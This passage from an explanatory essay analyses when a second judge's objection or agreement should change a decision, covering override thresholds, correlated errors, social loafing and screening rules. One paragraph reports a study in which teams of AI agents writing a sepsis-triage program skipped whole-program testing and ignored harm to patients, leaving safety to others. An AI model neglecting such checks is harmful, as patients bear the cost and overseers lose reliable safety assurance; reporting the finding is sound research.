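The expression also equals the second judge's accuracy at marking the first judge's answers, where a mark is correct if the second judge approves a right answer or excludes a wrong one. A judge who approved every answer would mark a share p of them correctly. Switching therefore helps only if the second judge marks more accurately than that.

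A judge who rarely objects can meet this standard while missing most errors. If α is 0.02 and β is 0.3, the judge rules out 60 of the 200 wrong answers and only 16 of the 800 right ones, so switching raises accuracy to 84.4 percent.

| In 1,000 cases, with p = 0.8 | Strict judge (α = 0.3, β = 0.7) | Cautious judge (α = 0.02, β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers ruled out | 240 | 16 |
| Wrong answers ruled out | 140 | 60 |
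| Accuracy after switching | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Answers left after withholding | 620 | 924 |
| Accuracy of those answers | 90.3% | 84.8% |

The strict judge is better for a hospital that can leave cases open, and the cautious judge is better for one that must always choose.

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, derives a more general condition for any attempt to repair an answer after an objection. If the repair corrects a fraction R of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction D of the right ones, it raises accuracy only when more than D/(R + D) of the objections are justified. Switching the answer to a yes-or-no question corrects every wrong answer and spoils every right one, so R and D are both 1 and more than half the exclusions must be justified. The strict judge's exclusions are justified in 140 of 380 cases (36.8 percent), and the cautious judge's in 60 of 76 (78.9 percent).

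The more accurate the first judge is, the harder the override threshold is to reach:

| First judge's accuracy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β/α must exceed | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| If β = 0.7, α must be below | 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.175 | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.007 |

A rule that helps can become harmful when the first judge improves. If the strict judge's rates stay the same, switching on every exclusion raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when the first judge is 60 percent accurate and lowers it by 10 when the first judge is 80 percent accurate. Even a second judge who catches every error makes the final decision less accurate than a 90 percent accurate first judge alone if α, the share of correct answers the second judge excludes, is above one in nine.

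A small test may not show which side of the threshold a judge is on. If the cautious judge's α were 0.08 instead of 0.02, switching would do slightly more harm than good. But in a test with 50 correct answers, a judge with α = 0.08 has about an 8 percent chance of ruling out no more than one of them, and so looking as careful as the real cautious judge.

It also helps to measure α and β separately for each answer the first judge gives. In the earlier example, the second pathologist misses half of all cancers but almost never raises a false alarm, so β/α is 50 when the first pathologist says no and only about 2 when the first says yes. The threshold is 4 in both cases, so the hospital should switch only when the first pathologist says no. Someone who looked only at the averages over both cases, α = 0.255 and β = 0.745, would get a ratio of 2.9 and wrongly conclude that switching never helps.

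### The cost of unanswered cases

With the strict judge, 90.3 percent of the remaining answers are correct, but 380 of the 1,000 cases have no answer. The first judge had answered 240 of those 380 correctly. In general, the share of cases that still get an answer is p(1 − α) + (1 − p)(1 − β).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) counts an unanswered case as a failure, so its success rate is the chance of accepting an answer multiplied by the accuracy of the accepted answers. With one answer per question, this rate is 0.62 × 0.903 = 0.56, well below the first judge's 0.80. Withholding an answer cannot raise this rate by itself, because it produces no new correct answers.

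Withholding an answer is worthwhile only when an open case does less harm than a wrong answer. Let a wrong answer carry a penalty of 1 and an open case a penalty of c. The first judge alone has a total penalty of 200 per 1,000 cases. Adding the strict judge makes the total 60 + 380c, which is lower if c is below 0.368. Adding the cautious judge instead makes it 140 + 76c, which is lower if c is below 0.789. Each limit equals the share of that judge's exclusions that withhold a wrong answer, so a hospital where open cases do a lot of harm needs a judge whose objections are usually correct.

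If the hospital passes the 380 open cases to a third judge, that judge must get more than 240 of them (63.2 percent) right for the overall result to beat the first judge's 800 correct answers. This may be difficult, because cases that two judges disagree about may be harder than average.

Hegde's experiment shows how much harm excluding answers can do with a real checker. Hegde gave grade-school maths problems to LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small language model from 2023, and turned the model's written steps for each answer into a short program. Hegde then changed one number in the problem, ran the program on the new number, and had the model solve the changed problem. The checker rejected the original answer if the program and the model gave different results.

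In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses seven and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, so she earns 18 dollars a day. The model multiplied 16 by 3, the number of eggs she eats for breakfast, and after further steps got 82 dollars. With a price of 5 dollars, the same steps would give 205, but the model answered 450, so the test rejected the original answer.

Of 847 answers, 268 were right and 579 were wrong. The test rejected 122 of the right answers and 484 of the wrong ones, so α was 45.5 percent and β was 83.6 percent. Excluding the rejected answers raised accuracy from 31.6 percent to 60.6 percent but left only 241 answers.

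The false exclusion rate was so high because the model solved only 28.6 percent of the changed problems. It could get the original problem right but fail the changed one, in which case the test rejected a correct answer. Passing the test was much stronger evidence than failing it, since a pass multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 3.32, while a rejection multiplied the odds that it was wrong by only 1.84. Hegde therefore counted a pass in an answer's favour but never counted a rejection against it.

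### More than two answers

Suppose a question has K possible answers, all equally likely at first, and the second judge rules one out. Let e be the chance that the excluded answer is the right one. Each remaining answer is then correct with probability

(1 − e)/(K − 1)

Each remaining answer has a greater than 1/K chance of being right exactly when e is less than 1/K. Excluding an answer at random would remove the right one with probability 1/K, so the judge only has to do better than that. With four answers and e = 0.1, the chance for each remaining answer rises from 0.25 to 0.30. If e is 0.4, it falls to 0.20, and the best guess is the excluded answer, which has a 0.40 chance of being right.

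Some exams use the same threshold. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they believe are wrong. Under the usual scoring rule, described in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018), a student answering a question with n options gains 1/(n − 1) points for each wrong option crossed out and loses 1 point for crossing out the right one. With five options, a student gains a quarter of a point or loses a whole one, so crossing out an option raises the expected score only if the chance that it is the right answer is below one in five.

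Vanderoost and colleagues used a scoring rule with a smaller penalty and smaller rewards for partial answers, but the break-even chance for crossing out one option is again one in five. They tried it in real exams for medical students at KU Leuven in Belgium. On about 15 to 19 percent of questions, the average student ruled out some options without settling on one. A single-answer format would not have recorded this partial knowledge.

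Knowing that the first answer is wrong is less useful when several others remain. Suppose there are four possible answers, and the hospital picks one of the other three at random whenever the cautious judge objects. It still loses the 16 correct answers the judge wrongly rules out, but on average it corrects only 20 of the 60 errors the judge catches. Accuracy rises to 80.4 percent, compared with 84.4 percent on a yes-or-no question. In Hegde's formula, R is now 1/3 while D is still 1, so switching helps only if more than three-quarters of the objections are justified. With K possible answers, random switching helps only if β/α exceeds (K − 1)p/(1 − p).

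A judge could also rule out answers one at a time until only one remains, but each exclusion adds another chance of removing the right answer. With four answers, if each of the three exclusions has a 10 percent chance of removing the right answer when it is still there, the right answer survives with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. This is much better than guessing, but a judge who can pick the right answer directly more than 72.9 percent of the time should do that instead.

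Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, found a similar problem in early language models. They reduced multiple-choice questions to two options and asked GPT-3.5 and various sizes of LLaMA-2 and Falcon to pick either the right option or the wrong one. Every model was less accurate on every set of questions when it had to pick the wrong option, even though the two tasks are logically the same, and the smaller models often did worse than chance. When the LLaMA-2 models eliminated options one at a time from full multiple-choice questions, their accuracy fell with each step.

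The gap was smaller for larger models, and all of these models are now several generations old, but the result still shows that a judge's accuracy at answering questions may not carry over to ruling answers out. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer 97.6 percent of the time when asked twice for the right option, but its choices by direct answer and by elimination matched only 86 percent of the time.

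### Reversing a judge who is worse than chance

When β is lower than α, the second judge approves wrong answers more readily than right ones. Aksu points out that swapping the judge's approvals and rejections then makes the verdicts useful again. The judge with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 rejects 240 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so if the hospital keeps only the answers this judge rejects, 240 of 260 are correct, or 92.3 percent. Swapping the verdicts changes α to 0.7 and β to 0.9. The ratio β/α is then about 1.3, still far below the 4 needed to switch answers.

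The same applies to a judge who gives full yes-or-no verdicts. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that an independent judge who is right 30 percent of the time is as useful as one who is right 70 percent of the time, provided everyone knows to reverse the first judge's verdicts. Their log-odds weights are −0.85 and 0.85, and only a judge who is right exactly half the time is of no use.

Judges this bad are probably uncommon, because a judge can be consistently wrong only if its verdicts depend on the truth in some way. A pathologist who mixes up the labels on a form can be wrong about nearly every slide, but only by first recognising what is on each one. Carelessness or ignorance usually produces verdicts closer to chance. The essay *reversed stupidity is not intelligence*, on LessWrong, notes that random answers to true-or-false questions are still right half the time, and that there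 are far more ways to be wrong than right. Negating the conclusion of a bad argument therefore doesn't produce a good conclusion.

A low score on a test may also be bad luck. A judge with a true accuracy of 55 percent has about a 13 percent chance of getting fewer than half of 100 test cases right. Reversing that judge's verdicts would lower their accuracy to 45 percent. Li's experiments combined many automated judges of AI responses, using cases with known answers to work out how much to trust each judge. Including weak judges usually made the combined probabilities more reliable, but Li still advises leaving out judges that are reliably below chance.

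Even a large sample of past cases doesn't help if the judge's bias changes. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* describes forecasting models for Limpopo, a province of South Africa. Some of the models were right well over half the time on the data used to build them, but less than half the time on new data. Reversing their forecasts on the new data would have worked, but nobody could have known to do that until the outcomes were in. The researchers concluded that those forecasts had no skill.

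## Measuring how often the two judges err together

Suppose a hospital tests two pathologists separately and finds that the first is right 80 percent of the time and the second 70 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the second will correctly diagnose 70 percent of the slides the first gets wrong. If they tend to get the same slides wrong, the second may correctly diagnose only a third of those slides, or none. The two accuracies don't show which case is true, so the hospital has to count how often both pathologists are wrong about the same slide.

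### The joint table

Every case belongs to one of four groups, depending on which judges are right. If the first judge's accuracy is p and the second's is q, the shares are:

| | Second judge right | Second judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First judge right | pq + c | p(1 − q) − c |
| First judge wrong | (1 − p)q − c | (1 − p)(1 − q) + c |

Here c is the covariance between the judges' records of right and wrong, which is the share of cases both get right minus the share expected if their errors were unrelated. With each judge's accuracy fixed, each extra case that both get right comes with one more that both get wrong and two fewer disagreements.

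The possible values of c depend on p and q, so it is easier to compare pairs of judges by their error correlation, φ:

c = φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

φ is 0 when the records are unrelated and 1 when the judges are right and wrong on exactly the same cases. Two judges can reach 1 only if they are equally accurate. With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, the second judge makes more errors than the first and must make some of them alone, so φ can't exceed about 0.76. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the same limit for pairs of medical tests. In the notation for judges, c can be at most the smaller accuracy minus pq.

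For 100 cases, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, the table changes with φ as follows:

| φ | Both right | Only first right | Only second right | Both wrong | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.0 | 24.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 90.3% |
| 0.20 | 59.7 | 20.3 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 86.1% |
| 0.39 | 63.1 | 16.9 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 82.8% |
| 0.58 | 66.6 | 13.4 | 3.4 | 16.6 | 80.0% |
| 0.76 | 70.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 77.8% |

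The error catch rate and the false exclusion rate follow from the same four shares:

β = q − c/(1 − p) and α = (1 − q) − c/p

Shared errors reduce both rates, but they reduce β more if the first judge is right more than half the time. At φ = 0.39, β is 0.34 instead of 0.70, and α is 0.21 instead of 0.30. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in patients. When two tests are positively dependent, the second detects a smaller share of the infections that the first missed.

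### Forced choices stay the same

The correlation doesn't affect which judge to follow when they disagree. The first judge alone is right in p(1 − q) − c of all cases and the second alone in (1 − p)q − c. The difference is p − q, because c cancels. Following the first judge gives 80 correct answers in every row of the table. Whether β/α exceeds the override threshold p/(1 − p) doesn't depend on c either, because it does so exactly when q exceeds p.

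This assumes, as before, that both answers are equally common and that each judge recognises both equally well. If one answer is rarer, shared errors do cost accuracy. In the earlier example with 10 percent positive cases, requiring a yes from both judges raised accuracy from 90 to 97.2 percent. If the judges' errors have a correlation of φ among positive and negative cases alike, this gain becomes

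p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)(1 − φ)

where p is the accuracy of each judge and r is the share of positive cases. At φ = 0.5, half the gain is lost and accuracy is 93.6 percent.

### What agreement is worth

When two judges agree, the chance that they are right is

(pq + c) / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2c)

If two judges have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, a verdict they agree on is correct 90.3 percent of the time when their errors are unrelated, but only 82.8 percent of the time when φ = 0.39. That is barely better than the first judge's 80 percent alone, so a patient in this situation shouldn't take much comfort from a second doctor's agreement. Above a φ of about 0.58, the second doctor's agreement should make the patient less confident.

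To find where this happens, set the expression above to be greater than p and collect the terms that contain c. If p is more than one half, agreement makes the first judge's answer more reliable exactly when

c < p(1 − p)(2q − 1)/(2p − 1)

For these two judges the limit is 0.107, which corresponds to a φ of 0.58. It is the chance threshold, β = α, in another form, since an answer that the second judge agrees with has survived a check. Subtracting the formula for α from the one for β gives

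β − α = (2q − 1) − c(2p − 1)/(p(1 − p))

and this is positive under the same condition. At the limit, α and β are both one in six.

Agreement can count against an answer, as the last row of the table shows. The second judge repeats all 20 of the first judge's errors and adds 10 of their own, so the first judge is right whenever the two disagree. This leaves all 20 of the first judge's errors among the 90 cases where they agree, an error rate of 20 in 90, compared with 20 in 100 overall.

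Agreement can lower confidence only if the second judge is less accurate than the first. If p and q are equal, the condition reduces to φ < 1, so agreement raises confidence unless both judges err on exactly the same cases. Two judges who are each right 80 percent of the time and have a φ of 0.5 are right in 85.7 percent of the cases on which they agree.

### Common causes

Judges can make the same mistakes without communicating. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and prevents them from talking to each other. They may still all be wrong because they have read the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are. They may also rely on the same false theoretical assumption, or all have headaches brought on by the weather.

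The argument relies on a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two things are correlated and neither affects the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once that cause is held fixed. The correct answer is one common cause of two judges' verdicts. Conditional independence requires the verdicts to be independent when only the correct answer is held fixed, so it fails when anything else influences both judges. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of a court where sunshine makes jurors see the good in a defendant. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the sun is out, and therefore that the next juror will acquit too.

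These correlations are usually positive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one person's correct verdict makes it more likely that the shared evidence is sound and the conditions are good, so others are more likely to be right too. An error makes it more likely that something has misled everyone.

A second judge can be entirely redundant when both judges rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe people in London who have to say whether the streets are wet in Windsor, a town some miles away. Each looks out of the window and says yes if the weather in London is bad. They may usually be right, but a second Londoner looking at the same sky adds nothing to the first. Phoning someone in Windsor would help much more. For the same reason, *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* describes it as reasonable to treat two diagnostic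 tests as conditionally independent only if they rest on different biology, such as examining the tissue by eye and testing for the microbe's genetic material.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Errors can also be correlated because some cases are harder than others. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of judges who are right 99 percent of the time on easy cases and 49 percent of the time on difficult ones. If the two kinds are equally common, each judge is right 74 percent of the time overall.

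Suppose two such judges make unrelated errors within each kind of problem. Both are wrong on about 13 percent of all problems, almost all of them difficult. If their errors were unrelated across all problems, two judges with an accuracy of 0.74 would both be wrong on fewer than 7 percent. Here φ is 0.32, and when the judges agree, they are right 82.4 percent of the time instead of 89.0. In this example c equals the variance of the judges' accuracy across problems, so the judges err together more often when difficulty varies more.

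If easy problems can be separated from difficult ones, the correlation between the judges' errors disappears within each group, but agreement on the difficult problems loses its value. Two judges who agree on a difficult problem are right only 48 percent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. People's errors become independent once enough circumstances are held fixed, but those circumstances may include misleading evidence, which makes the same people wrong more often than not. A hospital that sends only its most puzzling slides for a second reading therefore can't assume that agreement is as reliable as it was in a test on ordinary slides.

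### Following the first verdict

A second judge who knows the first verdict may adopt it, and this can be rational. A judge with an accuracy of 0.7 who wants to be right should always copy a colleague with an accuracy of 0.8, because the colleague's verdict has the greater log-odds weight.

The second judge's accuracy therefore rises from 70 to 80 percent, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy would conclude that its second pathologist had improved. But φ also rises to 1, α and β fall to zero, and the second opinion no longer adds any information to the first.

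*Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (Alpern and Chen, 2021) studies three jurors who vote one after another, know each other's abilities and want their own votes to be right. In the simplest version, each juror has one private piece of evidence pointing to yes or no. If the ablest juror votes first, the other two copy that vote. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the jury is then right 80 percent of the time, the same as its best member alone. With a secret ballot, it would be right 82.6 percent of the time, because the two weaker jurors could outvote the strongest.

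Alpern and Chen prove that when three jurors vote in turn, the most able should vote second. The third juror can then infer from the first two votes what both jurors saw, and take both into account if they conflict. When evidence varies in strength as well as direction, a secret ballot is more reliable for jurors of similar ability, but voting in the best order is more reliable when their abilities differ enough. With only two judges, it helps if the less accurate one speaks first, because the more accurate one then has less reason to copy.

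Real experts also follow verdicts when it makes them less accurate. In the experiment described earlier, in which pathologists reread skin biopsies, those who saw a more severe diagnosis than their own were 1.52 times as likely to make theirs more severe as those who saw none, according to *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). Those who saw a milder diagnosis were 1.38 times as likely to make theirs milder. Most of the pathologists still preferred to know the earlier diagnosis when giving a second opinion.

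### Relying on the other judge

People may also put in less effort when they know someone else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system for failures, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even when the researchers combined both partners' findings, these pairs did no better than individuals. When participants expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people on their own, and the pairs did better.

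Loafing can easily cancel the benefit of a second person. If someone working alone finds 80 percent of failures and each partner in a pair finds 60 percent, the pair will find 84 percent when their misses are independent. A correlation of only 0.17 between their misses reduces that to 80 percent, the same as one person working alone.

Seeing the first person's work seems to affect how the second person checks. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for rare targets in a task designed to resemble mammogram reading. When second inspectors couldn't see the first inspector's marks, they showed no sign of loafing, and people in pairs searched for longer than people working alone. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors, but found about as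 many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than individuals did. Cymek also describes an earlier document-checking experiment in which second readers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar in AI agents, which are language models that can run code and carry out long tasks. They asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep average costs below 1,000 dollars per patient, but no program could do both on these data. The teams' programs tended to catch fewer cases than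 the single agents' programs, and the difference was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team's. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which suggests that team members left the safety of the whole program to someone else. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the team's manager write a safety specification.

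The explanation was less convincing when the task was recommending news articles, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the difference in only one model. The agents were also dividing up a job, not answering the same question independently, so the study is evidence that teams neglect checks, but it doesn't measure φ.

### Judges who make different mistakes

Errors can also be negatively correlated, which means each judge is more likely to be right when the other is wrong. Suppose half of a laboratory's slides are breast tissue and half are skin. The first pathologist is right about all the breast slides and 60 percent of the skin slides. The second is right about 40 percent of the breast slides and all the skin slides. Their overall accuracies are again 0.8 and 0.7, but φ is −0.33. They agree on half the slides, and they are right about all of those because they are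 never wrong about the same slide.

This second pathologist catches all of the first's errors but also objects to 37.5 percent of the first's correct answers. Changing the answer after every objection would lower accuracy from 80 to 70 percent. If the laboratory knows what each pathologist is good at, it can instead follow the first on breast tissue and the second on skin and always be right.

Shapley and Grofman gave a stranger example with three voters. One is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. The other two are each right with probability r, independently of each other. If r is 0.9, a randomly chosen voter is right 60 percent of the time. A unanimous vote must be wrong, because one of the three voters is certain to be wrong.

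In this example, exactly two voters are right 81 percent of the time, so a majority vote has an accuracy of 0.81. Following the majority when the vote is split but rejecting a unanimous verdict raises the accuracy to 0.82, because it also gets the right answer in the 1 percent of cases where all three voters are wrong. No weighted vote could do this, because adding a vote for an answer never makes a weighted vote less favourable to that answer.

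Agreement between two of these voters is still good evidence. They are both right in 27 percent of cases and both wrong in 7 percent, so when they agree, they are right 79 percent of the time. Two independent voters with 60 percent accuracy would be right only 69 percent of the time when they agreed.

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *The significance of independent decisions in uncertain dichotomous choice situations*, reached the apparently opposite conclusion that independent voting is never worse than any pattern of interdependence. That can't be true of every kind of dependence if the voters' accuracies stay the same. Three independent voters with an accuracy of 0.6 have a majority accuracy of 0.648, below the 0.81 in Shapley and Grofman's example.

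### Too much agreement

Unanimity can be suspicious in more realistic situations too. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed police line-ups, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from a row of people. They assumed, based on experiments with staged crimes, that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. They also assumed that 1 line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not.

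If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, one identification raises the probability of guilt to 79 percent, two to 91 percent and three to 94 percent. Further identifications lower it, to about 59 percent with ten unanimous witnesses. Ten witnesses would rarely all pick the same person in a fair line-up, even if that person was guilty, so their unanimity mostly suggests that the line-up was biased. Even if only 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten identifications are weaker evidence than three.

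Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried capital cases with 23 judges, had to acquit a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. In the line-up model, if 23 witnesses were unanimous, the probability of guilt would be barely above one half.

The exact numbers depend on the assumption that a biased line-up affects every witness. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that the police might conduct the procedure properly for some witnesses and not for others. The example also shows a limit to what one can learn from comparing two judges. When the suspect is innocent, the correlation between two witnesses' errors in this model is only about 0.05. It would take well over a thousand line-ups to distinguish that from zero, yet someone who ignored the correlation would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence from ten witnesses.

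### Filling in the table

Measuring shared errors requires a set of cases that both judges have decided and whose correct answers are known. The cases should resemble those the judges will decide in practice, and the working conditions should be the same. If the second judge will normally see the first verdict, they should see it in the test as well. A second test, with that verdict hidden, would then show how much of the correlation between their errors comes from seeing it.

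Suppose the hospital tests its pathologists on 500 slides and gets these results:

| | Second judge right | Second judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge right | 316 | 84 | 400 |
| First judge wrong | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7. The false exclusion rate is α = 84/400 = 0.21, and the error catch rate is β = 34/100 = 0.34. The correlation can be calculated from the counts:

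φ = (316 × 66 − 84 × 34) / √(400 × 100 × 350 × 150) = 0.39

Only 100 of the hospital's 500 slides, the ones the first pathologist got wrong, help to estimate β. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to another, is √(0.34 × 0.66/100), or about 0.05. The true β is therefore probably between about 0.25 and 0.43, far below the 0.70 expected from independent errors. The evidence that β is above α is weaker, since the difference of 0.13 is only about two and a half times its standard error.

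Halving the standard error of β takes four times as many slides. A more accurate first judge also increases the number of slides needed, because someone who is right 95 percent of the time makes only about 100 errors in 2,000 slides. If the second judge's time is the main constraint, they can review all of the first judge's errors but only a sample of the correct answers. α and β will still be right, but the overall accuracy and φ will need reweighting.

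The rate at which the two judges disagree gives an estimate of c that doesn't require knowing the correct answer in every case. They disagree in a fraction p + q − 2pq − 2c of cases. With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, they should disagree 38 percent of the time if their errors are unrelated. If they disagree only 23.6 percent of the time, c is half the difference, or 0.072, which gives the same φ of 0.39. This works only if the hospital has measured both accuracies elsewhere and they also apply to the new cases.

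### What can distort the measurement

A single table for all cases can hide the errors that matter most. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives data on 1,309 patients who took the same test for bowel cancer twice. The first result was wrong for 130 patients, and the second was right for 66 of those, so β was 0.51, although the second test's overall accuracy was 0.91. But 129 of the first test's errors were false alarms, and the other was a missed cancer that the second test also missed.

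Fanshawe and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation separately for patients with cancer (0.67) and without it (0.48). If the errors had been independent, calling a patient positive when either test was positive would have caught 99 percent of cancers. It caught 9 of 10, the same as the first test alone. With so few cancers, the true figure could be much better or worse. After allowing for cancers that the medical records might have missed, the researchers estimated that the correlation among cancer patients was between 0.07 and 0.93.

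Separate tables also avoid a misleading correlation that arises when both judges find the same answer harder to recognise. Suppose two pathologists each correctly classify 95 percent of healthy slides and 65 percent of cancerous ones, half the slides are cancerous, and their errors are unrelated within each group. Combining the two groups produces a φ of 0.14 for their errors.

The choice of which cases to verify can distort the results even more. If a hospital investigates only the slides on which its pathologists disagree, it will never discover a slide that misled both. Medical studies have a similar problem when only patients with at least one positive result have a definitive examination, because nobody then knows how many patients with two negative results are ill. Researchers can estimate these shared errors by checking a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree as carefully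 as they check the disagreements.

Mistakes in the reference answers can distort φ in either direction. If the experts who supply those answers are misled by the same slides as the two judges, they will record shared errors as shared successes, which lowers φ. Random mistakes raise φ, because two judges who are both right will both appear wrong when the reference answer is wrong. If 5 percent of the reference answers are wrong at random, two judges with independent errors and accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 will appear to have a φ of about 0.06 instead of 0.

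When nobody has tested two judges on the same cases, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for the whole range of correlations that the separate accuracies allow. For accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, the judges could be right anywhere from 77.8 to 100 percent of the time when they agree. Researchers who have tested both judges on the same cases can remove this uncertainty for others by publishing the counts in the joint table along with the two accuracies.

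## Deciding what to do when the judges disagree

Two judges can disagree in two ways: the first says yes and the second no, or the first says no and the second yes. If every case needs an answer, each kind of disagreement has to end in a yes or a no, so only four rules are possible:

- Keep the first verdict both times.
- Switch to the second verdict both times.
- Answer yes only if both judges say yes. This overturns the first judge's yes but never a no.
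- Answer yes if either judge says yes. This overturns the first judge's no but never a yes.

A hospital that doesn't have to settle the matter with two votes can also withhold its decision or call a third judge.

Under the log-odds rule, following the more accurate judge is best when both answers are equally common, both errors are equally bad and each judge recognises both answers equally well. Medical screening rarely meets these conditions, because few of the people screened are ill and missing an illness is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

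### Both must say yes, or either may

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Two judges each recognise 80 percent of the ill patients (a sensitivity of 0.8) and 90 percent of the healthy ones (a specificity of 0.9), and their errors are conditionally independent. On average, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Ill patients found | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Cases left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
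| Follow one judge | 40 | 10 | 95 | 0 |
| Yes only if both say yes | 32 | 18 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Yes if either says yes | 48 | 2 | 180.5 | 0 |
| Withhold disagreements | 32 | 2 | 9.5 | 187 |
| Third judge settles disagreements | 44.8 | 5.2 | 26.6 | 0 |

Requiring both judges to call a patient ill is the most accurate rule. It gives the right answer for 97.3 percent of patients, compared with 89.5 percent for one judge and 81.8 percent when a call from either judge is enough. But accuracy isn't all that matters, and this rule misses 18 of the 50 ill patients, nearly twice as many as one judge does.

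The judges disagree about 187 patients, of whom 16 are ill and 171 are healthy. Requiring both treats all 187 as healthy, and accepting either treats them all as ill. Accepting either therefore avoids 16 misses but adds 171 false alarms, so it is the better rule if a miss is more than 171/16, or about 10.7, times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 5 times as bad, the total harm, counted in false alarms, is 99.5 for requiring both, 145 for one judge and 190.5 for accepting either. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the order reverses, and the totals are 369.5, 295 and 220.5.

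With two equally good judges, following only one of them is never the best of these rules, because a yes followed by a no is as strong evidence of illness as a no followed by a yes. Keeping the first verdict can make sense when the second judge is weaker. Suppose the second judge's sensitivity is only 0.7 and specificity only 0.8. There are then 6.3 healthy people for each ill one among patients to whom only the first judge says yes, and 24.4 among those to whom only the second does. The hospital should require both to say yes if a miss is less than 6.3 times as bad as a false alarm, accept a yes from either if it is more than 24.4 times as bad, and keep the first verdict in between. If the second judge is stronger, following the second verdict is best in the middle range.

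The last two rows of the table leave the disputed cases to someone else. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, withholding a decision is better than requiring both as long as an open case does less than 0.86 times the harm of a false alarm. A third judge as good as the first two reduces the total harm from 189.5 to 78.6, so the 187 extra readings are worthwhile if each is less than about 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Adding the third judge also finds more ill patients than using one judge, with fewer false alarms, whereas the two-vote rules reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. But the third verdict can't change the decision if a miss is less than 1.3 times or more than 48 times as bad as a false alarm.

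### What shared errors do to the rules

The more often the judges err together, the less the choice of rule matters. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5 among ill patients and also among healthy ones. Flagging a patient only when both judges say "ill" finds 36 ill patients with about 52 false alarms, and flagging when either says so finds 44 with about 138. Each figure is halfway between its value with independent errors and the value for a single judge. At a correlation of 1, the judges never disagree, and every rule finds 40 ill patients with 95 false alarms.

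A hospital that assumed the judges' errors were independent would expect fewer than 10 false alarms from requiring both to say yes, and would get more than five times as many. It would still choose the right rule, because halving the disagreements among both ill and healthy patients leaves their ratio at 10.7. The ratio changes if the judges share only one kind of error. If they tend to miss the same unusual cases of the disease (a correlation of 0.5) but their false alarms are unrelated, only 8 of the disputed patients are ill, and accepting a yes from either judge is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 21 times as bad as a false alarm.

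The same choice arises in security screening. In *Improving Performance in Detection Systems*, Martinez-Moyano models two officers who check the same people for threats and can act only when both are suspicious or whenever at least one is. Letting an attacker through usually does far more harm than stopping an innocent traveller, which favours acting on one officer's suspicion. But the model starts with officers who see the same information and weigh it the same way, because many agencies value uniform training. Officers trained to think alike are more likely to overlook the same attacker, in which case neither rule would stop the attacker.

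### Hierarchies and polyarchies

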